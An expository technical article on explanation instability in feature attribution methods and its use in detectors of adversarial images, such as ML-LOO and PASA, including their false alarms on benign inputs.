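# Explanation instability as a warning sign of brittle models, and its false alarms on unusual but legitimate inputs

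## What explanation instability is and how it is measured

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as scans into benign or malignant, or film reviews into positive or negative. Many classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's internal parameters why it put a particular input in a particular category. A common way to try to explain the result is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output.

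A classifier might give the four-word review "Warm, witty, tender, wise" a 0.94 probability of being positive. One attribution might assign 0.26 to "warm", 0.25 to "witty", 0.24 to "tender" and 0.23 to "wise", so all four words pushed the output up by about the same amount. (All figures for this review, here and below, are invented for illustration.)

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In the review, swapping a letter in "witty" or replacing "tender" with a near-synonym might flip the output to negative, though no human reader would change their mind. Szegedy and colleagues first fooled image networks this way in 2013, with pictures that looked the same as the originals.

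Explanation instability is how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, or when the explanation method runs again on the same input. A slight change to the input, such as added noise, a masked word, or a different spelling, is called a perturbation. Some researchers treat high instability as a warning that the model is brittle at that input, perhaps because an attacker altered the input, and they have built detectors on this idea. But unusual benign inputs, which nobody has altered to mislead the model, can also have unstable attributions. How often a detector wrongly flags them depends partly on the attribution method and partly on the measure of instability.

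### How the main methods compute scores

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes one word, runs the classifier again, and records how far the output falls. If the probability drops from 0.94 to 0.68 without "warm", then "warm" scores 0.26. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the same operation to words, phrases, single dimensions of a word's numerical representation, and units inside the network. If erasing a part improves the model's decision, the model was wrongly relying on that part. The method handles redundant words poorly, because if two words do the same job, deleting either one changes little and both score close to zero.

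Gradient methods measure how fast the output would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount. The score of feature $i$ is the derivative $\partial S/\partial x_i$, where $S$ is the model's score for the category in question; saliency maps use its absolute value. For text, the derivative is with respect to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model. One backward pass through the network computes every feature's score. But a derivative only describes the model's behavior very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

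Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in response, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The baseline could be a black picture for an image, or an embedding of zeros for text. The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. The output rises by 0.993 from the baseline at 0, but the plain gradient is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients gives the full 0.993. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps.

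LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. It represents the review as a row of ones and zeros, one per word, for present or absent. It then draws random subsets of the words, queries the model on each masked copy, and fits a linear model to the answers by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

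where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on a masked copy, $g(z')$ is the linear model's prediction for the same copy, and the weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the word scores. The copies are a random draw, so a second run on the same text can give different scores.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the words one at a time, in some order, and crediting each word with the change in output when it arrives. The SHAP score is a word's average credit over every possible order:

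$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

In this formula, $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when the model has only the features in $S$. Four words have 24 orders and 16 subsets. A text of several hundred words has far too many for any computer to evaluate, so Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted regression, as LIME does. It chooses the weights so that a regression on all the subsets would return the exact Shapley values.

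Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP all remove features and summarise how the output changes, a structure that Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) call removal-based in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, whether both are removal-based or one is gradient-based. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

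### Measures of instability

Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of scores that a method gives to input $x$, and $\phi_i(x)$ for the score of feature $i$. The most direct measure is the variance of each feature's score over $n$ perturbed copies $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$:

$$V_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(x^{(j)}) - \bar\phi_i\big)^2$$

with $\bar\phi_i$ the feature's mean score over the copies. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, use the same formula with repeated runs on one unchanged input in place of the copies, which isolates the randomness of the explanation method. Both uses differ from dispersion, the spread of the scores within a single attribution, on which a detector named ML-LOO relies.

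Variance ignores how large each perturbation was. The local Lipschitz ratio corrects for that by dividing the change in the attribution by the change in the input and keeping the largest value found near $x$:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed this measure and a weaker version for data such as categories, where a small continuous step makes no sense. The weaker version takes the maximum over test-set examples close to $x$. They point out that no value of the ratio is good or bad in itself, so it is useful only for comparisons.

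Maximum sensitivity drops the division. For a radius $r$,

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, preferred maximum sensitivity to the Lipschitz ratio because it stays finite as long as the scores do, and random sampling gives a usable estimate of it. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, the gradient can jump at a point, and the Lipschitz ratio across a jump has no upper limit. Maximum sensitivity is never more than $r$ times the Lipschitz ratio.

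The remaining measures discard the size of the scores and keep their order. Spearman's rank correlation compares the position of each feature in two rankings. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between a feature's two positions, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that stay among the highest $k$ after the perturbation. A close relative, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list.

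The choice among these measures can reverse the conclusion about stability. Suppose someone makes three copies of the four-word review, adding a little noise to the embeddings, and gets the following attributions.

| | Original | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| witty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| tender | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| wise | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
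| Distance from original | – | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Rank correlation with original | – | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Top-2 overlap with original | – | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

This attribution is stable when measured by distance. No copy moves it by more than 0.045, about 9 percent of its length of 0.49, and the largest variance of any word is 0.0002. If every copy lies 0.5 away from the original in embedding space, the Lipschitz ratio over the three copies is 0.09. The attribution is unstable when measured by top-2 overlap, since two of the three copies share neither of their top two words with the original. Copy C also reverses the whole ranking. The four scores are nearly tied, so shifts of 0.02 or 0.03 are enough to reorder them. Doubling every score would have the opposite effect, moving the attribution by 0.49, eleven times as far as in copy C, while the rank correlation and the overlap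 stayed perfect. A benign text that spreads its evidence evenly over many words would therefore set off an alarm based on top-$k$ overlap more easily than one based on distance.

Every measure also depends on whether it uses the worst copy or the average, and on how the copies are perturbed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, like Yeh and colleagues, use the worst copy. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, average the similarity over a neighbourhood of copies. They expect attributions to be steadier under copies that resemble real data than under random noise, which can produce inputs unlike anything in training. The same review could therefore look stable or unstable depending on whether the tester swaps in a plausible synonym or adds noise to the embeddings.

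Low instability also doesn't prove that an explanation is good. Yeh and colleagues note that an attribution that gives the same scores for every input has the lowest possible sensitivity but explains nothing. They therefore pair sensitivity with infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts for a perturbation and the change that actually occurs.

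### Early findings on fragile attributions

The first systematic work on explanation instability treated it as a problem with explanations rather than as a warning sign. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at AAAI in 2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou tried to change attributions without changing the predicted label. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and computed attributions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Then they searched for small pixel changes that would move importance away from the top-ranked pixels, shift the map's centre of mass, or move importance into a chosen region. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the picture correctly.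 Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

Ghorbani and colleagues' control condition is more informative about false alarms than their attacks. They changed every pixel by 8, up or down at random, with no attacker involved. For all three methods, the original and noisy images had on average less than 30 percent of their 1,000 most important pixels in common. They add that the noise altered local pockets of the maps but did not much change their overall shape. As in the four-word review, but at a larger scale, many features are nearly tied in importance and the measure depends on their exact order.

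In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven explanation methods on small tabular datasets, handwritten digits and a few natural photographs, searching around each input for the point with the highest Lipschitz ratio. On the digits, Gaussian noise hardly changed the classifier's probability but changed the explanations considerably, most of all for LIME and occlusion, an image version of leave-one-out. They also found a nearly indistinguishable copy of a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network gave it the same label, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the gradient map was very different. In general, the methods that only query the model were less stable than those that use its gradients.

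In 2019, Yeh and colleagues tested whether explanations could be made more stable without becoming less accurate. They used SmoothGrad, which averages each attribution over many noisy copies of the input. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, this cut maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But sensitivity stayed at 1.15 for gradients multiplied by the input on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At least on the digits, then, much of the instability in raw gradients was noise that averaging removes. A detector built on smoothed attributions would face less of that noise, though smoothing might also weaken any signal an attack leaves.

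### Why a curved boundary turns the scores

These studies mostly treated instability as a defect. Ghorbani and colleagues, however, argue that the gradient correctly describes the network both before and after a perturbation. If the two gradients differ greatly, the network itself is fragile there and the explanation method is working correctly. Instability could therefore help detect fragile networks.

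The argument rests on some calculus. Move the input by a small step $\delta$, and the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of $S$, which describes how quickly the slope itself changes. For a linear model $S = w^\top x$ the Hessian is zero, and the gradient is $w$ everywhere. For the next simplest case, a weighted sum passed through a curve, $S = g(w^\top x)$, each feature's score changes in relative terms by $w^\top\delta \cdot g''/g'$. If every feature moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, then $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, a sum that grows with the number of features. Many changes too small to notice add up to a large one, which fits the finding of Ghorbani and colleagues that the small CIFAR-10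 images resisted their attacks better than the larger ImageNet ones.

Geometrically, the gradient at any point is perpendicular to the contour along which the model's output stays constant, and the decision boundary between categories is one of those contours. Near a straight boundary, neighbouring inputs therefore have gradients that point the same way, but near a sharply bent one, a small change in the input turns the gradient. Hill and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and receive the same diagnosis from a model. With a jagged boundary, cholesterol is the top feature for one and sodium for the other; with a smoothed boundary, the explanations agree. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) proves that the principal curvatures of the constant-output surface determine how sensitive the gradient is. ReLU networks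 have kinks where this curvature is unbounded. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of the same function, lowers the maximum curvature and therefore the upper limit on how much an explanation can change.

A detector also has to infer an attack from an unstable gradient. An attacker who alters an input as little as possible will tend to stop just past the decision boundary. If the boundary bends sharply there, the gradient at the altered input is unstable, and so is the attribution. Hill and colleagues cite earlier research that connects complicated boundaries with vulnerability to attack. But the inference can fail in both directions. A linear classifier has constant gradients on both sides of its boundary, yet an attacker can still push an input across it, so a detector that relies on gradient instability would miss every such attack. An input can also sit on a kink in the model's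 surface while its label is safe. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most disturbs the attribution and the direction that most disturbs the prediction. They concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal, meaning that a change that disturbs one may not affect the other.

Removal-based scores are differences between model outputs, so the limit on how fast they can change depends on how steeply the output changes, whereas for gradients it depends on curvature. Lin and colleagues prove that, when the method fills in missing features from a fixed baseline or from the overall data distribution, the output on any subset of features changes no faster than the model's own output can. The limit is looser if the method fills in missing features according to the ones still present, as some versions of SHAP do. The attribution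 then also depends on how abruptly the likely values of the missing features change, which is a property of the data and has no bearing on whether the model is fragile.

### What else moves an attribution

An attribution can change sharply because of the model, the explanation method, or the way the input is represented. Only changes caused by the model are relevant to detecting brittleness.

Instability can come from the explanation method's settings as well as from random sampling. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit with a baseline of $(0,0)$, but gives all of it to $x_2$ with a baseline of $(1,0)$. A detector that keeps the baseline fixed avoids this source of instability.

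Representation is harder to hold fixed. A language model reads text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and a small change in spelling or spacing can split the same review into different tokens, with a different number of scores to compare. Images have a milder version of the problem. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, lists among its requirements that an attribution should not change under transformations that leave the network's output unchanged, such as adding a constant to every input value. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite work by Kindermans and colleagues in which most gradient-based methods failed under simple transformations of this kind.

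It is hard to tell from the attribution alone which of these causes was responsible. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of the altered data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. Hill and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a statistical model that separately estimates the uncertainty from a complicated decision boundary and the uncertainty from the explanation method, then combines them. They built it to warn users about unreliable explanations, not to detect attacks.

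### From a measure to an alarm

Nielsen and colleagues describe the ideal attribution map as one that does not change under small, harmless perturbations but is sensitive enough to reveal an attack. A detector approximates this by computing an instability score for each input and flagging every input that scores above a chosen threshold.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. A detector that flags 80 of 100 attacks and 50 of 1,000 benign inputs has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

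Researchers use the AUC to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three attacks have instability scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two benign inputs have scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. The exception is the attack at 0.4, which scores below the benign input at 0.5.

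All of these figures depend on which benign inputs the tester collected. Testers often set the threshold at the value that 95 percent of a benign sample stays under, which fixes the false positive rate at 5 percent for inputs like those in the sample. If the sample consists of tidy film reviews, that rate may not hold for a review in dialect, a pasted table or a page of source code.

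## The ML-LOO test of the spread within one explanation

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, made the early case for detecting attacks with feature attributions. They noticed that when an attacker alters a photograph too slightly for a person to see, its leave-one-out attribution scores change drastically and tend to spread out. Their detector, ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), uses that spread to flag attacks. A simple version uses only the classifier's final output, and the full version also uses its inner layers.

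### From masked pixels to an alarm

The simple version computes a leave-one-out attribution by setting each value of the image to 0 in turn. A picture from CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so this takes 3,072 masked copies. The score of value $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $c$ is the category that the classifier chose for the unmasked image, and $x_{(i)}$ is the copy with value $i$ masked. The detector then takes the interquartile range of the scores, which is the gap between the score a quarter of the way up the sorted list and the score three quarters of the way up:

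$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi(x)) = Q_{0.75}(\phi(x)) - Q_{0.25}(\phi(x))$$

The detector flags an image if the interquartile range is above a threshold. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median distance from the median. All three measures separated attacked from ordinary images, but the interquartile range had the highest AUC against each of the three attacks they compared.

The interquartile range ignores the top and bottom quarters of the scores. In an ordinary photograph, a few pixels on the object have high scores and the many background pixels score close to zero, so the middle half of the scores is tightly packed. Al Bared and Nassar (2021) rebuilt the detector in *Segmentation Fault* and give this as the intuition for why it works. They are more cautious than Yang and colleagues about assuming that every kind of attack widens the range.

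### Why a wide spread is not instability

The detector measures the spread of scores within one explanation, not instability, which is how much the explanation changes under noise. It uses masked copies of the image only to compute that one explanation. The three noisy copies of the four-word review from the previous section had the same scores as the original (0.23, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26) in a different order. The interquartile range is therefore 0.02 for the original and all three copies, even the one whose ranking was completely reversed. Conversely, a review whose scores stayed at 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02 under noise would have an interquartile range of 0.28 and no instability.

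Yang and colleagues still read a wide spread as a symptom of instability, conjecturing that attacks tend to push images into an unstable part of the decision surface. They build on Ghorbani and colleagues, who found that small perturbations can change gradient attributions, and Yeh and colleagues, who found that these attributions are less sensitive in networks trained to resist attacks. If changing the network steadies the attribution, the fragility probably comes from the network and not from the explanation method. Yang and colleagues support their conjecture with detection results but do not measure the decision surface itself.

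Part of the effect may come from how the classifier computes probabilities. In a classifier with two categories, the final step converts an internal score $z$ into a probability $p$, and a small change in $z$ changes the probability by about $p(1-p)\,\Delta z$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. If masking the pixels has the same small effects on $z$ in both cases, the leave-one-out scores are about 250 times larger in the first case, and so is their interquartile range. An attacked image just past the decision boundary would therefore have a wide range partly because its probability is near 0.5, and the same would be true of an unaltered photograph with a probability near 0.5.

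### Confident attacks and the middle layers

The same arithmetic explains why the simple version fails on adversarial images that the classifier labels with high confidence. An attacker can produce such images with Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label and lets the attacker set how confident the classifier should be in that label. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the range at the output layer, like earlier detectors, works mainly on images near the decision boundary.

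Their repair is to look inside the network. A confident adversarial image starts out almost identical to the original and ends up firmly in another category, so its internal representation must drift from one to the other as it passes through the layers. They expected neurons in the middle layers to still show some uncertainty. For a neuron $n$ with output $f_n$, the attribution is

$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$$

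and the detector takes the interquartile range for each neuron as before. This needs no extra runs of the classifier, because every masked copy already passes through the middle layers on its way to the output.

The result is a long list of ranges on different scales, since some neurons have much larger outputs than others. A logistic regression weights these ranges and combines them into a single probability that the image was attacked. The full version needs labelled examples of both ordinary and attacked images to learn the weights, while the simple version could set its threshold from ordinary images alone.

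### How well the full version detects attacks

Yang and colleagues tested the full version on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 categories). They used a small convolutional network for the digits, and a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet for the photographs. For each of six attacks, they made 2,000 adversarial images from test images that the network classified correctly. They trained the detector on 1,000 of these and their natural counterparts, and tested it on the other 1,000 and theirs. The benign images therefore include none that the classifier got wrong, which probably lowers the measured false positive rate.

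The table gives the results for the C&W attack. The last three columns show the share of attacks detected when the threshold is set to flag 1, 5 or 10 percent of the natural images.

| Images and network | AUC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
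| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |

The two CIFAR-10 rows differ by less than 0.02 in AUC, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent the detector catches 86 percent of attacks on one network and 33 percent on the other.

In most tests, ML-LOO beat three earlier detectors that also use the network's hidden layers. The exceptions were mostly at strict thresholds. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance (how far an input's internal values lie from those typical of each category) caught 48 percent of C&W attacks, while ML-LOO caught 33 percent. ML-LOO also did worse than one of the other detectors on JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, though the paper claims superiority only for attacks that limit the overall size of the change.

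In a second, harder experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the confidence setting of the C&W attack at random, so that the model's confidence was about the same on attacked and ordinary images, and trained the detector on the mixture. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detector had an AUC of 0.840 and caught 25 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The three competing detectors had AUCs between 0.62 and 0.65. The drop from 0.995 suggests that differences in confidence account for part of the earlier near-perfect results. The same detector had an AUC of 0.988 on high-confidence attacks but only 0.711 on low-confidence ones. The version modified to handle confident attacks was therefore weakest on images close to the boundary, where the simple version was meant to work.

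ML-LOO needs training examples, so its performance may depend on whether it was trained on the attack it faces. After training on C&W attacks against the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on DeepFool, JSMA and Boundary, which either keep the total change small or alter few pixels. It did less well on two attacks that cap how far any single pixel may move, with an AUC of 0.879 on PGD, which takes many small steps, and 0.796 on FGSM, which takes one large step. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 4 percent of the FGSM attacks, compared with 82 percent after training on FGSM itself. Yang and colleagues conclude from the transfer results that attacks may share common features, though the FGSM result suggests that they share only some.

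### Independent reruns

Al Bared and Nassar tested the detector on their own CIFAR-10 network, keeping leave-one-out attribution. With a single interquartile range from the predicted category's output, their best general-purpose classifier reached an AUC of 0.946 on C&W attacks but only 0.74 to 0.75 on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. Using 3,810 neurons raised those three figures to between 0.79 and 0.84. The signal was still present but much weaker than in the original paper.

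They also found the method slow, taking about 80 seconds to compute the attributions for 128 tiny images on a data-centre graphics card. Blacking out whole segments of the picture instead of single pixels cut the time to about 10 seconds and left the AUC from a single range almost unchanged. The detector still needs attacked images for training.

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) retested the simple version without using attack examples to set it up. Their paper, *PASA*, introduces a separate detector based on how attributions change under noise. They call the retested version U-LOO, for unsupervised, though it computes attributions with Integrated Gradients rather than leave-one-out. It flags an image if the interquartile range of its attributions is above a threshold learned from 2,000 benign images. They tested it on 1,000 correctly classified images and 1,000 adversarial ones for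 each of 14 attack settings, which covered five methods at various strengths, and repeated the sampling ten times.

The test's average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST, 0.65 on CIFAR-100, 0.61 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, 0.51 on a CIFAR-10 VGG network, and 0.45 and 0.47 on two ImageNet networks. Outside MNIST, the test was often close to guessing. It caught 9.3 percent of C&W attacks on the VGG network at a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent.

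Some of the ImageNet results are worse than guessing. For C&W attacks the AUC was 0.11 on one network and 0.15 on the other, so the attacked image had the wider range in only 11 or 15 percent of pairs. Because the attacks usually narrowed the spread, a rule that flags wide ranges would mostly flag clean images here, which justifies Al Bared and Nassar's caution.

The rerun does not refute the published figures for the full detector, because it left out the hidden layers and the training on attacks and used a different attribution method. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues had already found that method less effective than leave-one-out. The rerun's attacks were also stronger. Its weakest PGD setting allows each pixel to move by 8/255, about the same as the strongest PGD setting in Yang and colleagues' confidence experiment. But strength and confidence can't fully explain the low scores, because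 the AUC on the two CIFAR-10 networks was only 0.54 and 0.55 even for C&W attacks at zero confidence, which should suit the simple version best. Al Bared and Nassar reported an AUC of 0.946 for C&W with leave-one-out, but their network and attack settings were different, so the gap may not be due to the attribution method alone. The rerun does show that the spread of a standard attribution, with a threshold set on benign images, is not a dependable way to detect attacks on photographs.

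The good result on MNIST may be partly due to the digits' black backgrounds. Masking a black pixel changes nothing, so its leave-one-out score is zero. Integrated Gradients also gives it zero if the baseline is a black image. Most of a clean digit image is black, so the interquartile range of its scores is at or near zero. An attack that slightly changes every pixel turns part of the background slightly grey, so those pixels get nonzero scores and the range widens. If so, the detector is partly responding to a grey background, and a genuine digit scanned from grey paper could trigger a false alarm. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bhusal and colleagues tested such images, since both took their benign digits from the standard collection.

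### A sibling method that masks the top pixels

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) ranks an image's pixels by Integrated Gradients, blacks out those that contribute most to the decision, and checks whether the label changes. The test doesn't depend on the spread of the scores or their stability. Jha and colleagues hypothesise that an adversarial image gets its wrong label from a small, concentrated set of features, whereas ML-LOO relies on Yang and colleagues' finding that adversarial images have more spread-out scores. Both can be true of different attacks, but evidence concentrated in a small part of the picture would barely affect the interquartile range, which excludes the top quarter of the scores.

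Stickers are the clearest case of concentrated evidence. Jha and colleagues added stickers to 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make the network classify them as a banana, a toaster or a baseball. Among the photographs that fooled the network, blacking out the top 0.4 percent of pixels changed the label in 98 to nearly 100 percent of cases. For attacks spread over the whole image, the figure was 71 to 97 percent, depending on the method.

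The same masking changed the label of 33 percent of the unaltered photographs. On MNIST, blacking out the top 20 percent changed the label of 53 to 72 percent of attacked digits and 19 percent of unaltered ones. An alarm triggered by these label changes would catch most attacks, but it would also flag those unaltered photographs and digits.

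## The PASA test of how an explanation changes under noise

The paper that contains the U-LOO rerun is mainly about a different detector, PASA (Prediction and Attribution Sensitivity Analysis), which measures explanation instability directly. PASA adds random noise to an input and measures how much the attribution scores and the model's output change. Bhusal and colleagues tested it on images and network traffic. On colour photographs, benign images generally changed more under noise than attacked ones, the opposite of what the case for instability detectors would suggest.

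### One noisy copy, two distances

For each input $x$, PASA makes one noisy copy $x' = x + \eta$. The noise $\eta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation is a fixed fraction, the noise spread, of the gap between the largest and smallest values in the input. The detector then computes two numbers:

$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x') - Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|\mathrm{IG}(x',u) - \mathrm{IG}(x,u)\|_1$$

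$\delta_1$ is the prediction sensitivity and $\delta_2$ is the attribution sensitivity. $Z(x)$ is the list of logits, the raw category scores that a network converts into probabilities at its last step, and $\mathrm{IG}(x,u)$ is the Integrated Gradients attribution with baseline $u$. The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences, so if a classifier's three logits move from (4.0, 1.0, −2.0) to (3.1, 1.4, −1.6), $\delta_1$ is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7.

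Using logits avoids the distortion that probabilities near 0.5 caused in the simple version of ML-LOO. The choice of Integrated Gradients also has some support, since a steadier explanation method should add less noise of its own. In *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*, Bhusal, Alam and colleagues compared explanation methods on a classifier of malicious PDF files. Maximum sensitivity, where lower means steadier, was 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, 0.25 for LIME and 0.73 for plain gradients.

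To set the thresholds, Bhusal and colleagues ran PASA on 5,000 benign training images from each collection and chose the values that would flag 1, 5 or 10 percent of a separate benign sample. This step needs no attacked examples, but they did use them to choose the noise, trying a range of standard deviations and keeping the one that best separated benign from attacked inputs. The chosen standard deviations were 0.0005 for network traffic, 0.005 for MNIST, 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.35 for ImageNet. The ImageNet noise is large, with a standard deviation of about a third of the pixel range, so on ImageNet PASA measures something closer to resistance to heavy corruption.

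Using one noisy copy keeps the test fast, at about 0.016 seconds per image against 0.054 for U-LOO. But with one copy, a borderline image could pass on one run and fail on the next, because the noise is drawn at random each time.

### Two conflicting rules for the alarm

Bhusal and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the decision rule. In their account of the design, PASA flags an input if either sensitivity fails its threshold. In their account of the evaluation, PASA accepts an input if either sensitivity meets its threshold, so it flags only inputs that fail both. The design rule would flag a benign image whose logits barely change under noise but whose attribution changes a lot, while the evaluation rule would accept it.

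The choice between the two rules strongly affects the false alarm rate. Suppose each threshold on its own flags 5 percent of benign inputs. The design rule, which flags an input that fails either test, then has a false positive rate between 5 and 10 percent, and 9.75 percent if the two signals are independent. The evaluation rule, which flags only inputs that fail both, has a rate between 0 and 5 percent, and 0.25 percent if they are independent. The design rule catches more attacks. Bhusal and colleagues do not state which rule produced their results. They also give no formula for combining the two sensitivities into the single score per image that an AUC requires.

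### Benign photographs change more than attacked ones

On MNIST, as usually expected, noise changed the logits and attributions of benign digits less than those of attacked digits. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it changed those of benign images more. The CIFAR-10 images whose logits changed least were those produced by the strongest attacks.

Bhusal and colleagues explain the reversal by where images lie relative to the training data. Handwritten digits occupy a small, simple region of the space of possible images. Benign digits sit well inside it and tolerate noise, while noise pushes attacked digits out of it, which changes the output sharply. Colour photographs have many more dimensions, and benign ones tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so noise easily moves them into a different region. On this account, extra noise makes little difference to attacked photographs because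 they already lie outside the region the training data covers.

As evidence, the PASA paper projects the network's internal features onto a plane for 10,000 benign training images and FGSM-attacked copies of them. The attacked MNIST digits overlapped with the benign ones, while the attacked CIFAR-10 images mostly fell outside the benign region. This is suggestive, but projecting many dimensions onto a plane can distort distances, and the projection doesn't directly measure how the model responds to noise. The comparison also changes both the dataset and the noise strength, since the CIFAR-10 noise was 30 times as strong as the MNIST noise relative to the range of pixel values.

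Whatever the cause, instability cannot serve as a general sign of attack. A detector that flags the least stable inputs would work on the digits, but on the photographs it would mostly flag benign images. There, PASA has to treat too little change as the warning sign. A sample of benign inputs shows the normal range of change but not whether attacks will fall above or below it. Flagging both extremes would avoid the choice, but half of the allowed false alarms would then go to the side with no attacks.

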